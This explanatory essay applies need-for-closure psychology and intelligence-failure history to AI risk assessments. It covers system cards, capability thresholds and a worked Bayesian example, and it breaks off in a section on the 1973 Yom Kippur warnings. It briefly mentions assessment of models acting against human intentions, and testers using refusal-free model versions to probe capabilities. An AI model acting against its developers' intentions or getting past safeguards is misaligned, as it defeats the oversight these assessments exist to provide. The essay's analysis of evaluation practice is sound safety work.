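# Demands for decisive answers and premature closure in AI risk assessment

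## What an AI risk assessment decides, and when a verdict comes too early

In an AI risk assessment, a developer, government body or outside evaluator judges how much harm a model could do and what safeguards it needs. The harms are usually severe, such as help with a biological weapon or an attack on critical computer systems. Assessors have test scores, the opinions of experts who have tried the model, and experience with earlier models. This evidence rarely settles the matter, but somebody still has to decide, often by a fixed date.

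Psychological research on the wish for a definite answer is relevant to judgement in that position, and so are official inquiries into intelligence failures in which analysts settled on a conclusion too soon, notably in Israel in 1973 and over Iraq's weapons in 2002. Neither concerns AI, and nobody appears to have measured the wish for definite answers among people who assess AI models, so any claim about their psychology is an inference from other fields. AI companies' actions and conclusions are better documented.

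### One assessment, from testing to publication

On September 1, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026), more than 200 pages of test results and safety judgements for a new model that it offers in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards, for customers the company has vetted. The card's treatment of chemical and biological weapons is a useful example.

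Anthropic tests copies of the model from different points in training and bases its final judgment on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Some testers used a version without the usual refusals, because a model that declines to answer can look less capable than it is. Experts tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help, then rated its contribution from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading specialist). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long automated virology tasks, both above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as the level worth noting. In a separate exercise, teams of biologists used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease, and graders could not reliably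 tell the specialists' plans from the generalists'.

Assessors then compare the model with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the developer says stricter safeguards are needed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, contains two relevant thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce specialists a team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. No test score translates directly into either threshold, so assessors have to argue from the scores whether the model has reached it.

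Anthropic concluded that the model does not reach CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Its wording on CB-1 varies within the same document. In the summary, the company judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities, and adds that it holds its judgement on these weapons "with some uncertainty". In the fuller discussion, it writes that whether the model has them is "difficult to say with full confidence", and conservatively treats the model as if it did. After the test results, it concludes only that the model "may" cross the threshold. The summary errs towards caution, so the difference probably does little harm here, but anyone who reads only the summary gets a firmer answer than the detailed pages support.

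Under Anthropic's policy, a designated staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves deployment decisions based on the risk assessments. The company follows a longer procedure for its risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months to argue how much risk its models pose and why. Subject experts draft the report, colleagues look for gaps in method and evidence, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination. The board normally learns of the decision afterwards, and its approval is necessary only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose.

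Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff compile test results for an internal Safety Advisory Group. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or formally defer an answer by asking for deeper research when it lacks the evidence to make a recommendation. Company leaders make the final decision, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI is rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so these steps may change.

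The assessment process continues after the document is published. OpenAI released its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3. Six days later it expanded the card's discussion of limitations, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. On September 22 it corrected results from a health evaluation that it had set up wrongly.

### Who wants the answer

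Executives have to approve or refuse a launch, and they cannot tell which to do from a page of qualifications. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the advisory group's task as recommending whether a model is "safe enough to deploy". Executives also care about speed. OpenAI gave more frequent releases as one reason for revising its framework in 2025, and wanted tests that could keep up with them.

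Regulators need a clear answer because a rule that applies above a threshold is hard to enforce if nobody will say which side of it a model falls on. Company frameworks have already served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that California and dozens of countries now want mandatory audits of AI, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. Ministers must choose between warning, restricting and waiting, and they answer in public for whichever they choose.

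The public cannot run the tests, so a plain answer on the day a product appears is worth more to most people than a careful one a year later, but often they get neither. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 model releases by nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine of the 31 had results at or before launch. The companies may have run other tests in private. Outside evaluators could give a more independent answer, and Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with them. But Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports doubts about both the science and the evaluators' independence.

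### Closure, errors and confidence

Psychologists use the term *need for cognitive closure* for the desire for any definite answer rather than uncertainty. *Specific closure* is the desire for one particular answer, such as "the model is safe to release". An executive who would be equally relieved by a firm yes or a firm no on release wants any definite answer, but one who has already booked the launch event probably wants a yes. Either desire can lead people to seize on the first answer that early evidence suggests and then resist changing it.

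*Premature closure* means ending an inquiry when further evidence could still change the decision and would be worth gathering. It is a fault in the inquiry that can occur without any psychological cause, as when a patient committee stops too early because its budget ran out. An assessor who hates ambiguity may still stop at the right time.

A wrong verdict is either a *miss*, which rules out a real danger, or a *false alarm*, which finds a danger that doesn't exist. The two errors usually do different amounts of harm, and to different people.

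Two other terms, likelihood and analytic confidence, are easy to confuse. *Likelihood* is how probable the assessor thinks a claim is. *Analytic confidence* is how good the evidence and reasoning behind that likelihood are, and so how much new information could change it. For example, one of Anthropic's automated tests measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and still pass the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens, and Anthropic's threshold for even "low concern" was all ten. An assessor with only this result would assign a low likelihood to the model doing the task reliably. But Anthropic warns that the automatic grading may reject workable designs and pass ones that would produce no functioning virus. The assessor should therefore have low confidence in that likelihood, since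 a better grader could change it a lot in either direction.

In practice, the estimate of a risk and confidence in the evidence for it affect each other. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophe from its models acting against human intentions as "low rather than very low", and attributes the change to its increased uncertainty after recent incidents. Without that explanation, a reader could not tell whether the company had found more danger or trusted its evidence less.

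### A standard for "too early"

Every inquiry has to stop somewhere, and an assessor who waits can nearly always get more evidence. So a verdict came too early only if another test was worth waiting for, not just because one was possible. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

A developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model costs 100, in whatever unit of harm one likes, and holding back a harmless one costs 5. The other two outcomes cost nothing. With no more testing, the expected losses are:

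- Release: 0.10 × 100 = 10
- Hold: 0.90 × 5 = 4.5

The developer should hold, even though the model is probably harmless.

Now suppose a further test is available. It gives a positive result for 80% of dangerous models and a negative one for 90% of harmless models. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance of danger after a positive result:

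(0.80 × 0.10) / (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 47%

Among 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous, and 80 of those would test positive. The other 900 would be harmless, but 90 of them would also test positive. So 80 of the 170 positives would be dangerous. Of the 830 negatives, only 20 would be dangerous, or about 2.4%.

| Test result | Chance of this result | Chance the model is dangerous | Better choice | Expected loss of that choice |
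|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 17% | 47% | Hold | 2.65 |
| Negative | 83% | 2.4% | Release | 2.41 |

Weighted by how often each result occurs, the two losses give an expected loss of 0.45 + 2.00 = 2.45 with the test. The lowest expected loss without it was 4.5, so the test reduces expected loss by 2.05. If running the test, including the delay, adds less than that to the expected loss, stopping the assessment now is premature closure, but if it adds more, the developer should stop.

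The test helps only when the result is negative, because the developer can then release a model it would otherwise have held back. After a positive result, it holds the model back as it would have done without the test. For every thousand models tested, the developer now releases 20 dangerous ones and 810 harmless ones, whereas a policy of holding everything back would have released none. The expected loss still falls, because releasing the harmless models avoids more loss than releasing the dangerous ones adds.

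An accurate test is worth running only if its result could change the decision. With these costs, holding is the better choice whenever the chance of danger is above 5/105, or about 4.8%. If the developer had started at 30%, a negative result would lower the estimate only to about 9%, and the developer would still hold. If it had started at 0.5%, a positive result would raise the estimate only to about 4%, and the developer would still release. The test can change the decision only if the starting estimate lies between roughly 0.6% and 18%.

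The weak point in this calculation is the 100 and the 5, which nobody knows for a real model. The person deciding also may not bear both losses. Suppose the developer would bear only 20 of the 100, because the rest of the harm would fall on strangers, and the delay from testing adds a loss of 1.5. If all the harm counts, testing is best, with an expected loss of 3.95 against 4.5 for holding. But a developer counting only its own share expects to lose 2 by releasing at once and 2.35 by testing first, so it would release the model untested, even with sound arithmetic and no psychological failing.

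### Stopping early, and the case for speed

So stopping early can be right. Anthropic may skip its most laborious studies for models that do not push the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change the assessment. This is the reasoning of the worked example without the numbers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, relied partly on a comparison with the more capable Fable 5, whose risk of acting against human intentions the company had assessed as very low. If a more capable model is safe, a less capable one with no new worrying traits probably is too. But any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over to the new one, and within weeks Anthropic had raised its overall rating of that risk from very low to low.

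There are also general reasons to decide quickly. Delaying a beneficial model harms the people it would have helped. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give the people who protect computer systems an advantage over attackers. It urges governments to agree on safeguards now and strengthen them as they learn, rather than wait for perfect ones. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. A model can also do damage before anyone has finished assessing it, since companies run their models internally long before release.

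The first two arguments come from companies that earn money by releasing models, which is a reason to check them but not to dismiss them. The defender's window helps only if defenders get the model first and use it. Every developer can make the argument from competition, and if all of them accept it, nobody waits. A short delay can also help a lot. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports finishing one round of tests three days after a three-month limit. The extra days gave its teams time to improve their methods for drawing out the model's capabilities, and the company lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

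### Acting before the question is settled

The danger from a model in internal use is a strong reason to take precautions quickly, but an institution can take them before it reaches a verdict on whether the model is harmful. In the worked example, the right choice was to hold the model even though it had a 90% chance of being harmless.

In August 2026, OpenAI acted on Astra before it had a definite answer about the model's hacking ability. After a few days of tests, it concluded that it "cannot rule out" the highest level in its framework, and it published that conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It tightened security around the model and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new standard. It did not announce until September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that further testing had led it to believe the model was at that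 level. If OpenAI had waited for that answer before acting, Astra could have spent more than three weeks under weaker controls.

Precautions have drawbacks. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive security work. Precautions can also make it less urgent to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic notes that it may spend less time discussing that question once the necessary protections are in place. This is reasonable while the protections hold. If someone gets past them, the amount of damage depends on what the model can do, and the company may have stopped investigating that by then.

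## How time pressure and the wish for a definite answer change judgement

An inquiry can also stop because the people running it want an answer and believe they have one. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski has studied that wish, which he calls the need for closure, since the early 1980s. The best-known statement of his theory is Kruglanski and Webster's *Motivated closing of the mind* (1996). In their account, the need for closure differs from person to person, but circumstances can also raise or lower it in anyone. An institution that wants careful judgements therefore has to think about its staff's working conditions as well as whom it hires.

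### From wanting an answer to defending it

Kruglanski (2004), in *The Psychology of Closed-Mindedness*, argues that people's need for closure grows when an answer would be useful or when being without one is unpleasant. A deadline increases the need because an answer lets people act in time. An answer also lets them stop thinking, so the need should rise with anything that makes thinking laborious, such as noise, fatigue, alcohol or a dull task. It should also rise among colleagues who admire decisiveness, and whenever someone has to give a judgement.

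Fear of a serious mistake makes people slower to reach a judgement, as does expecting to have to justify it. Roets (2007) likewise writes in *The need for closure concept disclosed* that people generally search longer when a lot is at stake. So the high stakes of an AI assessment should make assessors slower to settle, while the deadline and the difficult, ambiguous evidence should make them quicker. The theory has no common scale for these pressures, so it cannot predict which will be stronger in a given case.

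A strong need for closure makes people want an answer as soon as possible (*urgency*) and want to keep it for as long as possible (*permanence*). Urgency leads them to seize on whatever early evidence points to an answer. Once they treat that tentative answer as fact, permanence matters more, and they freeze, giving little weight to evidence that might reopen the question.

The need for closure can make people easier or harder to persuade, depending on whether they have already made up their minds. Kruglanski, Webster and Klem tested this in 1993 with a mock jury. Each participant read about a civil suit between an airline and a lumber company, then discussed it with a supposed fellow juror who secretly worked for the experimenters and took the opposite side. Half the participants had also read a legal analysis that gave them grounds for a firm opinion. In some sessions, a rickety printer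 ran noisily throughout. The noise made participants who hadn't read the analysis move further towards their partner's view and spend less time arguing, but it made those who had read it harder to persuade. The same pattern appeared when the experimenters used a questionnaire to measure each person's usual need for closure instead of using noise.

This result supports the theory, since it's hard to see why mere irritation would push the two groups in opposite directions. It is less helpful outside a laboratory, where nobody knows when an assessor's hunch becomes a conviction, so an observer can use the theory to explain either stubbornness or pliability after the fact.

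People who want closure also consider fewer possible answers. Mayseless and Kruglanski showed participants enlarged photographs of parts of common objects, such as a comb, taken from odd angles. Participants told that clear-cut opinions are linked to intelligence listed fewer guesses than a neutral group, while those told that accurate recognition is linked to intelligence listed more. In several other experiments, people with a raised need for closure were more confident in their judgements although they had examined less information. Kruglanski suggests that people who haven't thought of the alternatives have little reason to feel unsure. He adds that this happens unconsciously, and that people feel they have considered about the right amount of information whether or not their need for closure is raised. If he is right, an assessor's feeling of having been thorough is poor evidence that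 they were.

The kind of evidence people look for changes as well. In another experiment, participants had to check whether a stranger belonged to a profession, for example whether he or she was an architect. Those with a high need for closure tended to ask about features typical of architects. Those whom the experimenters had motivated to avoid closure more often asked about features that would separate an architect from, say, a painter. Bayes' rule shows why the second kind of question is better:

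odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | architect) / P(evidence | painter)

If 80% of architects and 80% of painters are creative, the ratio of the two rates is 1, so learning that the stranger is creative doesn't change the odds that they are an architect rather than a painter. A test that dangerous and harmless AI models pass equally often is equally uninformative, even if it closely resembles the danger in question.

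### Deadlines, fatigue and the fear of being judged

Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, ran three experiments with 200 high-school students and 144 women training as teachers. They varied participants' time pressure and fear of having their judgement evaluated, and examined three seemingly unrelated errors: relying too much on what one learns first (the *primacy effect*), ethnic stereotyping, and staying too close to a number one has just considered (*anchoring*). They expected time pressure to increase all three and fear of evaluation to reduce them.

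In the experiment on first impressions, the primacy effect grew with time pressure and shrank when participants expected to account for their judgements. The anchoring experiment was about compound probabilities. If a plan has five steps, each with an independent 90% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, but people tend to start from the 90% and adjust downwards too little. If a system has five parts, each with an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, but people tend to start from the 10% and adjust upwards too little. Kruglanski and Freund's participants generally made both kinds of mistake more under time pressure and less when they were accountable.

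If this carries over to AI, a hurried assessor would overestimate the chance that an attack succeeds when every one of several steps must work, and underestimate the chance that at least one of several safeguards fails. Haste could then cause both false alarms and missed risks in the same assessment.

Freund, Kruglanski and Shpitzajzen (1985), in *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy*, repeated the work on first impressions in three experiments, varying how they created the two pressures. In one they again used a time limit. In the other two they set no special deadline, and instead asked some participants for a single overall judgement of a person and others for judgements on several dimensions. To make participants fear a mistake, they used either the prospect of being evaluated or the harm an error might do to the person being judged. All three experiments came out as predicted.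 The single overall judgement is the most interesting part for AI assessment, because asking for a yes-or-no verdict on a model creates a similar pressure, which a longer schedule would not remove.

Webster, Richter and Kruglanski (1996), in *On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired*, studied students who had just sat a long final exam. These students gave more weight than students who weren't tired to the first things they learned about a person, but the difference disappeared when students had to account for their impressions. Kruglanski describes an experiment on judging a job candidate in which people with a higher need for closure asked for fewer pages of material beforehand, while people who would have to answer for their judgement asked for more.

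Accountability cancelled the effect of fatigue in one experiment, so it looks like a promising remedy, but it may not cancel the effect of a deadline on AI assessors. Kruglanski and Freund had predicted that time pressure would matter *more* when people feared evaluation, presumably because someone with nothing to fear will settle on the first answer with or without a deadline. AI assessors have deadlines and also know that others will judge their work.

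The audience probably matters too. In these experiments, people answered to researchers who had no obvious stake in the conclusion. Under Kruglanski's theory, answering to someone who admires decisiveness should raise the need for closure. Being accountable to an executive who is waiting for a clear yes or no may therefore make an assessor more prone to premature closure.

### Wanting one particular answer

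Most of these participants had no reason to prefer one answer to another, but a developer that hopes to release a model does. Experiments on medical tests are a better guide to this desire for a particular answer, or "specific closure". Ditto and Lopez gave people a test for an invented enzyme deficiency. Those whose result pointed to the deficiency took longer to decide that the test had finished. In another version, everybody was told they had the enzyme, but some heard that it protected against pancreatic disease and others that it made the disease more likely. The second group listed more recent irregularities in their lives that might have spoiled the test.

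In 1998 Ditto and other colleagues gave participants a plausible reason to doubt the test. They said that unusual blood sugar could produce a false result, and described this as either fairly likely or unlikely. Participants with good news ignored this information and rated the test as equally accurate in both cases. Those with bad news used it sensibly, doubting the test when a false result was likely and accepting it when one was unlikely. Their wish for a good result did not lead them to dismiss bad news from a test they had reason to trust.

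Staff at an AI company could make the same mistake without anyone being dishonest, by looking for faults in a test that found danger, often with good reason, and leaving a reassuring test unexamined. Outsiders could check for this by comparing how often the company reruns or regrades tests after each kind of result. Someone who only wanted to finish would be equally willing to stop after either result. But there is little research on this. In 2004 Kruglanski knew of no experiments on whether a welcome anchor has more influence than an unwelcome one, and he thought the effects of wanting a particular answer on group consensus had received too little study.

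### Groups near a deadline

When people have to decide together, wanting an answer also means wanting agreement, and a dissenter makes agreement harder to reach. In 1991 Kruglanski and Webster tested how Tel Aviv scout groups reacted to dissenters while choosing a site for their two-week work camp. One option was an established kibbutz with swimming pools, lawns and tennis courts. The other was a new desert settlement without indoor bathrooms, which the idealistic scouts overwhelmingly preferred. In each group the experimenters recruited a moderately popular member to argue for one of the sites, then measured how the other members' opinion of that person changed.

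The others' opinion of a member who agreed with the group did not change significantly at any stage. Their opinion of a member who argued for the comfortable kibbutz did not fall when the objection came near the start of the discussion, but it fell substantially when the same objection came near the deadline.

Some groups heard the objection equally late, but their deadline was extended so that they had as much time left as the groups that heard it early. They also turned against the dissenter, though significantly less than the late groups without an extension. The remaining hostility may have arisen because the group had already had time to form a firm view during the discussion. If so, extra time at the end won't fully make up for failing to ask for objections early.

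Follow-up experiments at the University of Maryland used noise instead of a deadline. Students who favoured drug tests for athletes had to reach a consensus on a case, and they rated a dissenter lower when the room was noisy. In a later version, noise had no such effect in groups that could decide by majority vote. Noise evidently made people hostile to a dissenter only when that person could prevent the group from finishing. A committee that can decide with a dissent on the record may therefore treat its dissenters better than one that has to be unanimous.

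In *Motivated cognition and group interaction*, De Grada, Kruglanski and colleagues (1999) videotaped four-person student groups playing managers who had to divide a cash reward among deserving employees. One of their two studies compared five groups of people who scored high on the need for closure with five groups of low scorers. Members of the high-scoring groups reported more pressure to conform, and observers who did not know which groups were which also saw more of it. Speaking time was less equal in the high-scoring groups, because some members were better than others at continuing to speak when people tried to interrupt.

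In 2003 Pierro and colleagues found a similar imbalance in 12 groups at the University of Rome. In the groups with a high need for closure, the people who held the floor were also more likely to seem autocratic to observers. Ten and twelve groups are small samples, and personality scores, not deadlines, separated the groups. But Pierro's last study used time pressure, and the discussion again centred on fewer people.

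A few dominant speakers do the most harm when the quiet members know something the others don't. In a 1993 experiment by Webster, groups of three chose between candidates for a student office. The best candidate had six points in favour and two against, while a weaker one had four of each. But each member had read different information, which made the weaker candidate look best. They could find the mistake only by sharing what they alone knew.

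Webster gave groups vodka in orange juice to raise their need for closure and asked them to choose a candidate. Some of the relevant information was known only to individual members. The more alcohol the groups drank, the less of this private information they mentioned and the less often they chose the best candidate. Alcohol affected neither result when members expected to explain their decision on tape. AI risk assessments also divide evidence among specialists, so a team that mostly discusses what everyone already knows could miss something important.

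A group's first answer can outlast the people who proposed it. Livi had two confederates in each three-person group argue for low estimates in a marketing exercise, then replaced the members one at a time until none of the original members remained. Over eight rounds, the low estimates persisted more strongly in groups that worked in noise. A safety team with high staff turnover could similarly inherit an old assumption about its models.

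In *Group as epistemic providers*, Kruglanski, Pierro and colleagues call this pattern "group-centrism". It overlaps heavily with groupthink, Irving Janis's term for what happens when members of a close-knit group care more about unanimity than about weighing the alternatives. Every committee has to converge eventually, but Hart, who studied groupthink in government, faults groups that converge too early and too narrowly.

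### Motivation or mental capacity

Fatigue, noise and alcohol make people want to stop thinking, but they can also make people worse at it, and a deadline cuts the time available regardless of what people want. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that their own result may reflect reduced ability, since the students may have had less mental capacity left after the exam. The effect of accountability doesn't rule this out, because people can sometimes make up for tiredness by trying harder.

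The best evidence that motivation affects judgement comes from an experiment in which Webster made the task seem dull without making it harder. Participants heard a speech criticising student exchange programmes and had to infer the speaker's real opinion. People often take such a speech as sincere even when they know that the speaker did not choose which side to argue. Some participants expected to watch a comedy video next, which made the task seem tedious, while others expected a lecture on multivariate statistics. Compared with a control group, those expecting the comedy made this error more, and those expecting the lecture made it less.

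Deadlines probably affect both motivation and capacity. Kossowska, Bukowski and Czarnek (2014), in *Two routes to closure*, describe earlier work in which noise and time pressure affected performance even on easy tasks, which suggests an effect on capacity. In another study, an imposed time limit led people to stop reasoning too early and make more mistakes, particularly when the crucial information came late. Encouraging people to value quick reasoning instead led them to rely more on information that fitted what they already believed.

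Kossowska and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 111 students named the ink colour of words such as "red" while ignoring their meanings. A conflicting word slowed students with a raised need for closure by an average of 123 milliseconds, compared with 166 milliseconds for the others. This difference is hard to explain as a loss of capacity and suggests that wanting closure can help people ignore distractions. But the effect was small (partial η² = 0.048, or about 5% of the variation that other factors left unexplained), and it was statistically significant only when the researchers combined results from two methods of raising the need for closure.

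The two explanations call for different remedies. If deadlines affect judgement mainly through motivation, requiring assessors to justify their conclusions may be enough. If deadlines affect judgement by reducing assessors' capacity, that requirement won't help, and assessors need more time, rest or colleagues. More time should help in either case.

### The dispute over the questionnaire

*Individual differences in need for cognitive closure* (Webster and Kruglanski, 1994) introduced the questionnaire on which much of the evidence depends. Webster and Kruglanski designed it to measure a single need, which they thought showed itself in five ways: a desire for predictability, a preference for order, discomfort with ambiguity, decisiveness and closed-mindedness. Steven Neuberg and two colleagues objected in 1997 that decisiveness is largely separate from the other four, so the questionnaire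 measures more than one thing and two people with the same total score may have little in common. They also thought that the rest of the scale largely duplicated an existing measure of the need for structure.

People who say they decide quickly may be describing an ability rather than a wish. Roets and Alain Van Hiel revised the Need for Closure Scale in 2007 to separate the two. But Gendi, Rubin and Sanatkar note in *Understanding the relation between the need and ability to achieve closure* that researchers have found inconsistent relations between the need and the ability, possibly because modified scales measure slightly different things.

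The dispute weakens findings that compare high and low scorers, including most of the group studies in Rome. It is less of a problem for experiments in which researchers imposed a deadline or noise on only some participants. These experiments are also more relevant here, because a company can change its release dates more easily than its assessors' personalities.

### When wanting an answer makes people look harder

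A need for closure sometimes makes people put in more effort rather than less. Strojny, Kossowska and Strojny (2016), in *When the Need for Closure Promotes Complex Cognition*, review experiments that found this. Consumers with a high need for closure looked for less information when they knew the product and already had an opinion about it, but looked for more when they had to choose between two unknown brands. *Disparate roads to certainty* (2018) reviews a growing number of cases in which people with a high need for closure put more effort into a problem, and kept a more open mind, than people with a low one.

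These findings fit the theory reasonably well, because people who want an answer have a reason to keep looking until they find one. But they challenge the simple view that pressure for an answer always reduces thought. For AI assessment, they suggest that a wholly unfamiliar ability may be less of a problem than a new version of a familiar model, because assessors of the new version start with an answer left over from the last one.

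### The replication record

Kruglanski cites several replications of the finding on first impressions, but he was an author of every one. They mostly used new methods to raise the need for closure, which shows that the result doesn't depend on one procedure but also means that they were not exact repeats. Researchers who try many variations and report only the successful ones can build up such a record partly by luck. One protection is to preregister a study, which means publishing the plan before collecting the data.

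In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) ran four preregistered studies, with 898 participants in all, to test whether people stay closer to an anchor when they have less time. They found no such effect. They were testing a different theory, in which people start at the anchor, move away from it in steps and stop too soon, but both theories predict stronger anchoring under time pressure.

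| Study | What participants estimated | Time limit | Did anchors shift the estimates? | Did time pressure increase the shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lengths of rivers | For the whole set | Yes | No |
| 2 | Distances between cities, on a visual scale | For each question | Mixed results | No |
| 3 | Numbers of letters in a grid, by choosing between two options | For each question | No | No |
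| 4 | Classic questions from earlier anchoring research | For each question | Yes | No |

The river study is a weaker test of time pressure than it looks, because the deadline hardly made participants feel more hurried. Those with two minutes for 30 rivers scored 3.88 on a question about hurrying, against 3.82 for those with no limit. The anchors did have a strong effect. Estimates averaged about 1,570 kilometres longer with high anchors than with low ones, for rivers of the same average length.

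The timings help explain why. Most people under the limit answered only 12 to 17 questions in a median of 124 seconds, or roughly 7 to 10 seconds each. People without a limit took a median of 266 seconds for all 30, or about 9 seconds each. So the deadline seems to have made people skip the later questions, without much change in how long they thought about each one they answered.

The second and third studies are also hard to interpret, because time pressure can hardly strengthen an effect that is weak or absent. The fourth study is the strongest evidence against the prediction, since the anchors influenced answers and the time limit applied to each question. It doesn't directly refute Kruglanski and Freund, whose participants judged compound probabilities. Earlier tests by other researchers gave mixed results, and Röseler and colleagues note that none of those was preregistered either.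 For now, anchoring is poor evidence that deadlines make people freeze on a first answer.

Other recent research mostly concerns the need for closure as a personality trait. Baldner and Pierro, in *"Closing" on Group-Centrism*, pooled studies of how the trait correlates with moral values. *Need for cognitive closure predicts preference for similar others and reduced diversity* reports, from four correlational studies and a preregistered experiment, that people with a high need for closure were less inclined to mix with people unlike themselves and had fewer people with whom to discuss important matters. This gives some support to the link between the need for closure and a preference for agreement, but it doesn't concern deadlines. Nobody appears to have repeated the scout experiment, or the early ones on first impressions, in a large preregistered study.

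### From student experiments to expert assessment

The participants in these experiments were mostly students who spent minutes on a one-off task. Even the group discussions in Rome lasted only 46 minutes on average. An AI assessment can take weeks. Assessors can sleep on a conclusion, reread the evidence and run another test, and they keep written records that colleagues can challenge. This should give them more chances to correct a hasty first impression. But a schedule of several weeks may still end in a few rushed days, when the team has to combine its results and agree on the wording.

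Expertise could help or hurt. A virologist is better able than a student to see which result would separate a dangerous model from a harmless one. But experts also bring opinions of their own, and in the jury experiment the people with grounds for a firm opinion were the ones who resisted persuasion under noise.

Participants in the experiments on first impressions made a fairly mild mistake when they favoured the early information, because the early and late information was equally relevant. But an AI risk assessor who settles on a judgement based on results from early versions of a model is relying on evidence about a different and possibly less capable system.

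The laboratory experiments make it reasonable to suspect that deadlines, fatigue and demands for a single answer lead people to rely more on early evidence and tolerate less disagreement. The evidence is better for first impressions and the treatment of dissenters than for anchoring, but even the better evidence comes largely from one circle of researchers. The sizes of the laboratory effects are almost no guide to how large any effect would be in a company.

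Researchers have had to use historical cases to study how experts behave over months with lives at stake. Kruglanski, for example, has helped apply the theory to the Israeli intelligence analysts who misjudged the threat of war in 1973. Such cases involve the experts and high stakes that laboratory studies lack, but they have no comparison group that faced the same evidence without the pressure.

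## A duty to give clear answers: Israeli military intelligence in 1973

On October 6, 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces along the Suez Canal and on the Golan Heights. Israel kept a small regular army and relied on its intelligence service for enough warning to call up the reserves. The warning came less than ten hours before the attack. Israel recovered and won the war, but more than 2,600 of its soldiers died.

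Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate, was responsible for giving that warning. Its officers had excellent sources and months to think, but their director thought he had a duty to give his superiors a clear answer.

### The belief that ruled out a war

Aman's analysts relied on a theory that Israelis later called "the conception". Under this theory, Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and disable the main airfields, and Syria would not attack without Egypt. In practice, the analysts expected no war until Egypt acquired long-range aircraft and Scud missiles.

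The theory had a sound basis. Israel had good information about the Egyptian general staff's thinking in 1971 and 1972, and the generals did doubt that they could fight without better aircraft. But during 1972 President Anwar Sadat settled on a smaller war. His army would cross the canal and hold a strip of the Sinai under cover of ground-based anti-aircraft missiles, and he would use the crisis to force negotiations. This plan did not need long-range aircraft, but Aman kept treating Egypt's lack of them as evidence that it would not attack. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by ruling out a danger because its model lacks one ability, when an attacker has found a method that doesn't require that ability.

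Major General Eli Zeira, Aman's director, reasoned that going to war would be a mistake for Egypt, according to his *Obituary* in The Jewish Chronicle. He was arguably right about the military balance, but Sadat could expect to lose an all-out war and still think a limited one worth fighting.

Most of the following warnings come from Ben-Zvi (1995), in *Perception, Misperception and Surprise in the Yom Kippur War*.

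| Date in 1973 | Warning |
|---|---|
| September 24 | Israel's northern commander reports that Syrian tanks are massing at an unprecedented rate |
| September 25 | King Hussein of Jordan visits Israel in secret and warns of war |
| September 29 | Egypt's supposed exercise includes the largest stockpiling of ammunition yet reported |
| October 1 | Egyptian troops clear minefields and move bridging equipment to the canal |
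| October 4 | Photographs show an unprecedented Egyptian build-up, and Soviet aircraft arrive to evacuate advisers' families |
| Night of October 5 | A senior Egyptian source tells the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, that war will start the next day |

Hussein had better evidence than rumours. Brookings' *Enigma* reports that Jordan had recruited a Syrian division commander who knew his country's war plan.

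Aman thought that the Syrians were preparing to defend themselves and that the Egyptians were holding an exercise, as they had before. Both explanations were plausible given only the troop movements. An army moves towards the front for an exercise as well as for an attack, so the movements were weak evidence either way. The evacuation was much stronger evidence of an attack, because an exercise is no reason to fly families home. Zeira later testified that the evacuation had troubled him and that he had no clear explanation for it. Aman still called the probability of war low.

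### Zeira, Bandman and the clear estimate

*Intelligence Failure and Need for Cognitive Closure* (Bar-Joseph and Kruglanski, 2003) attributes much of the surprise to a high need for closure among leading intelligence officers. It concentrates on Zeira and on Yona Bandman, who headed the Egyptian branch of Aman's research department, and argues that both men stuck to the accepted view that an attack was unlikely.

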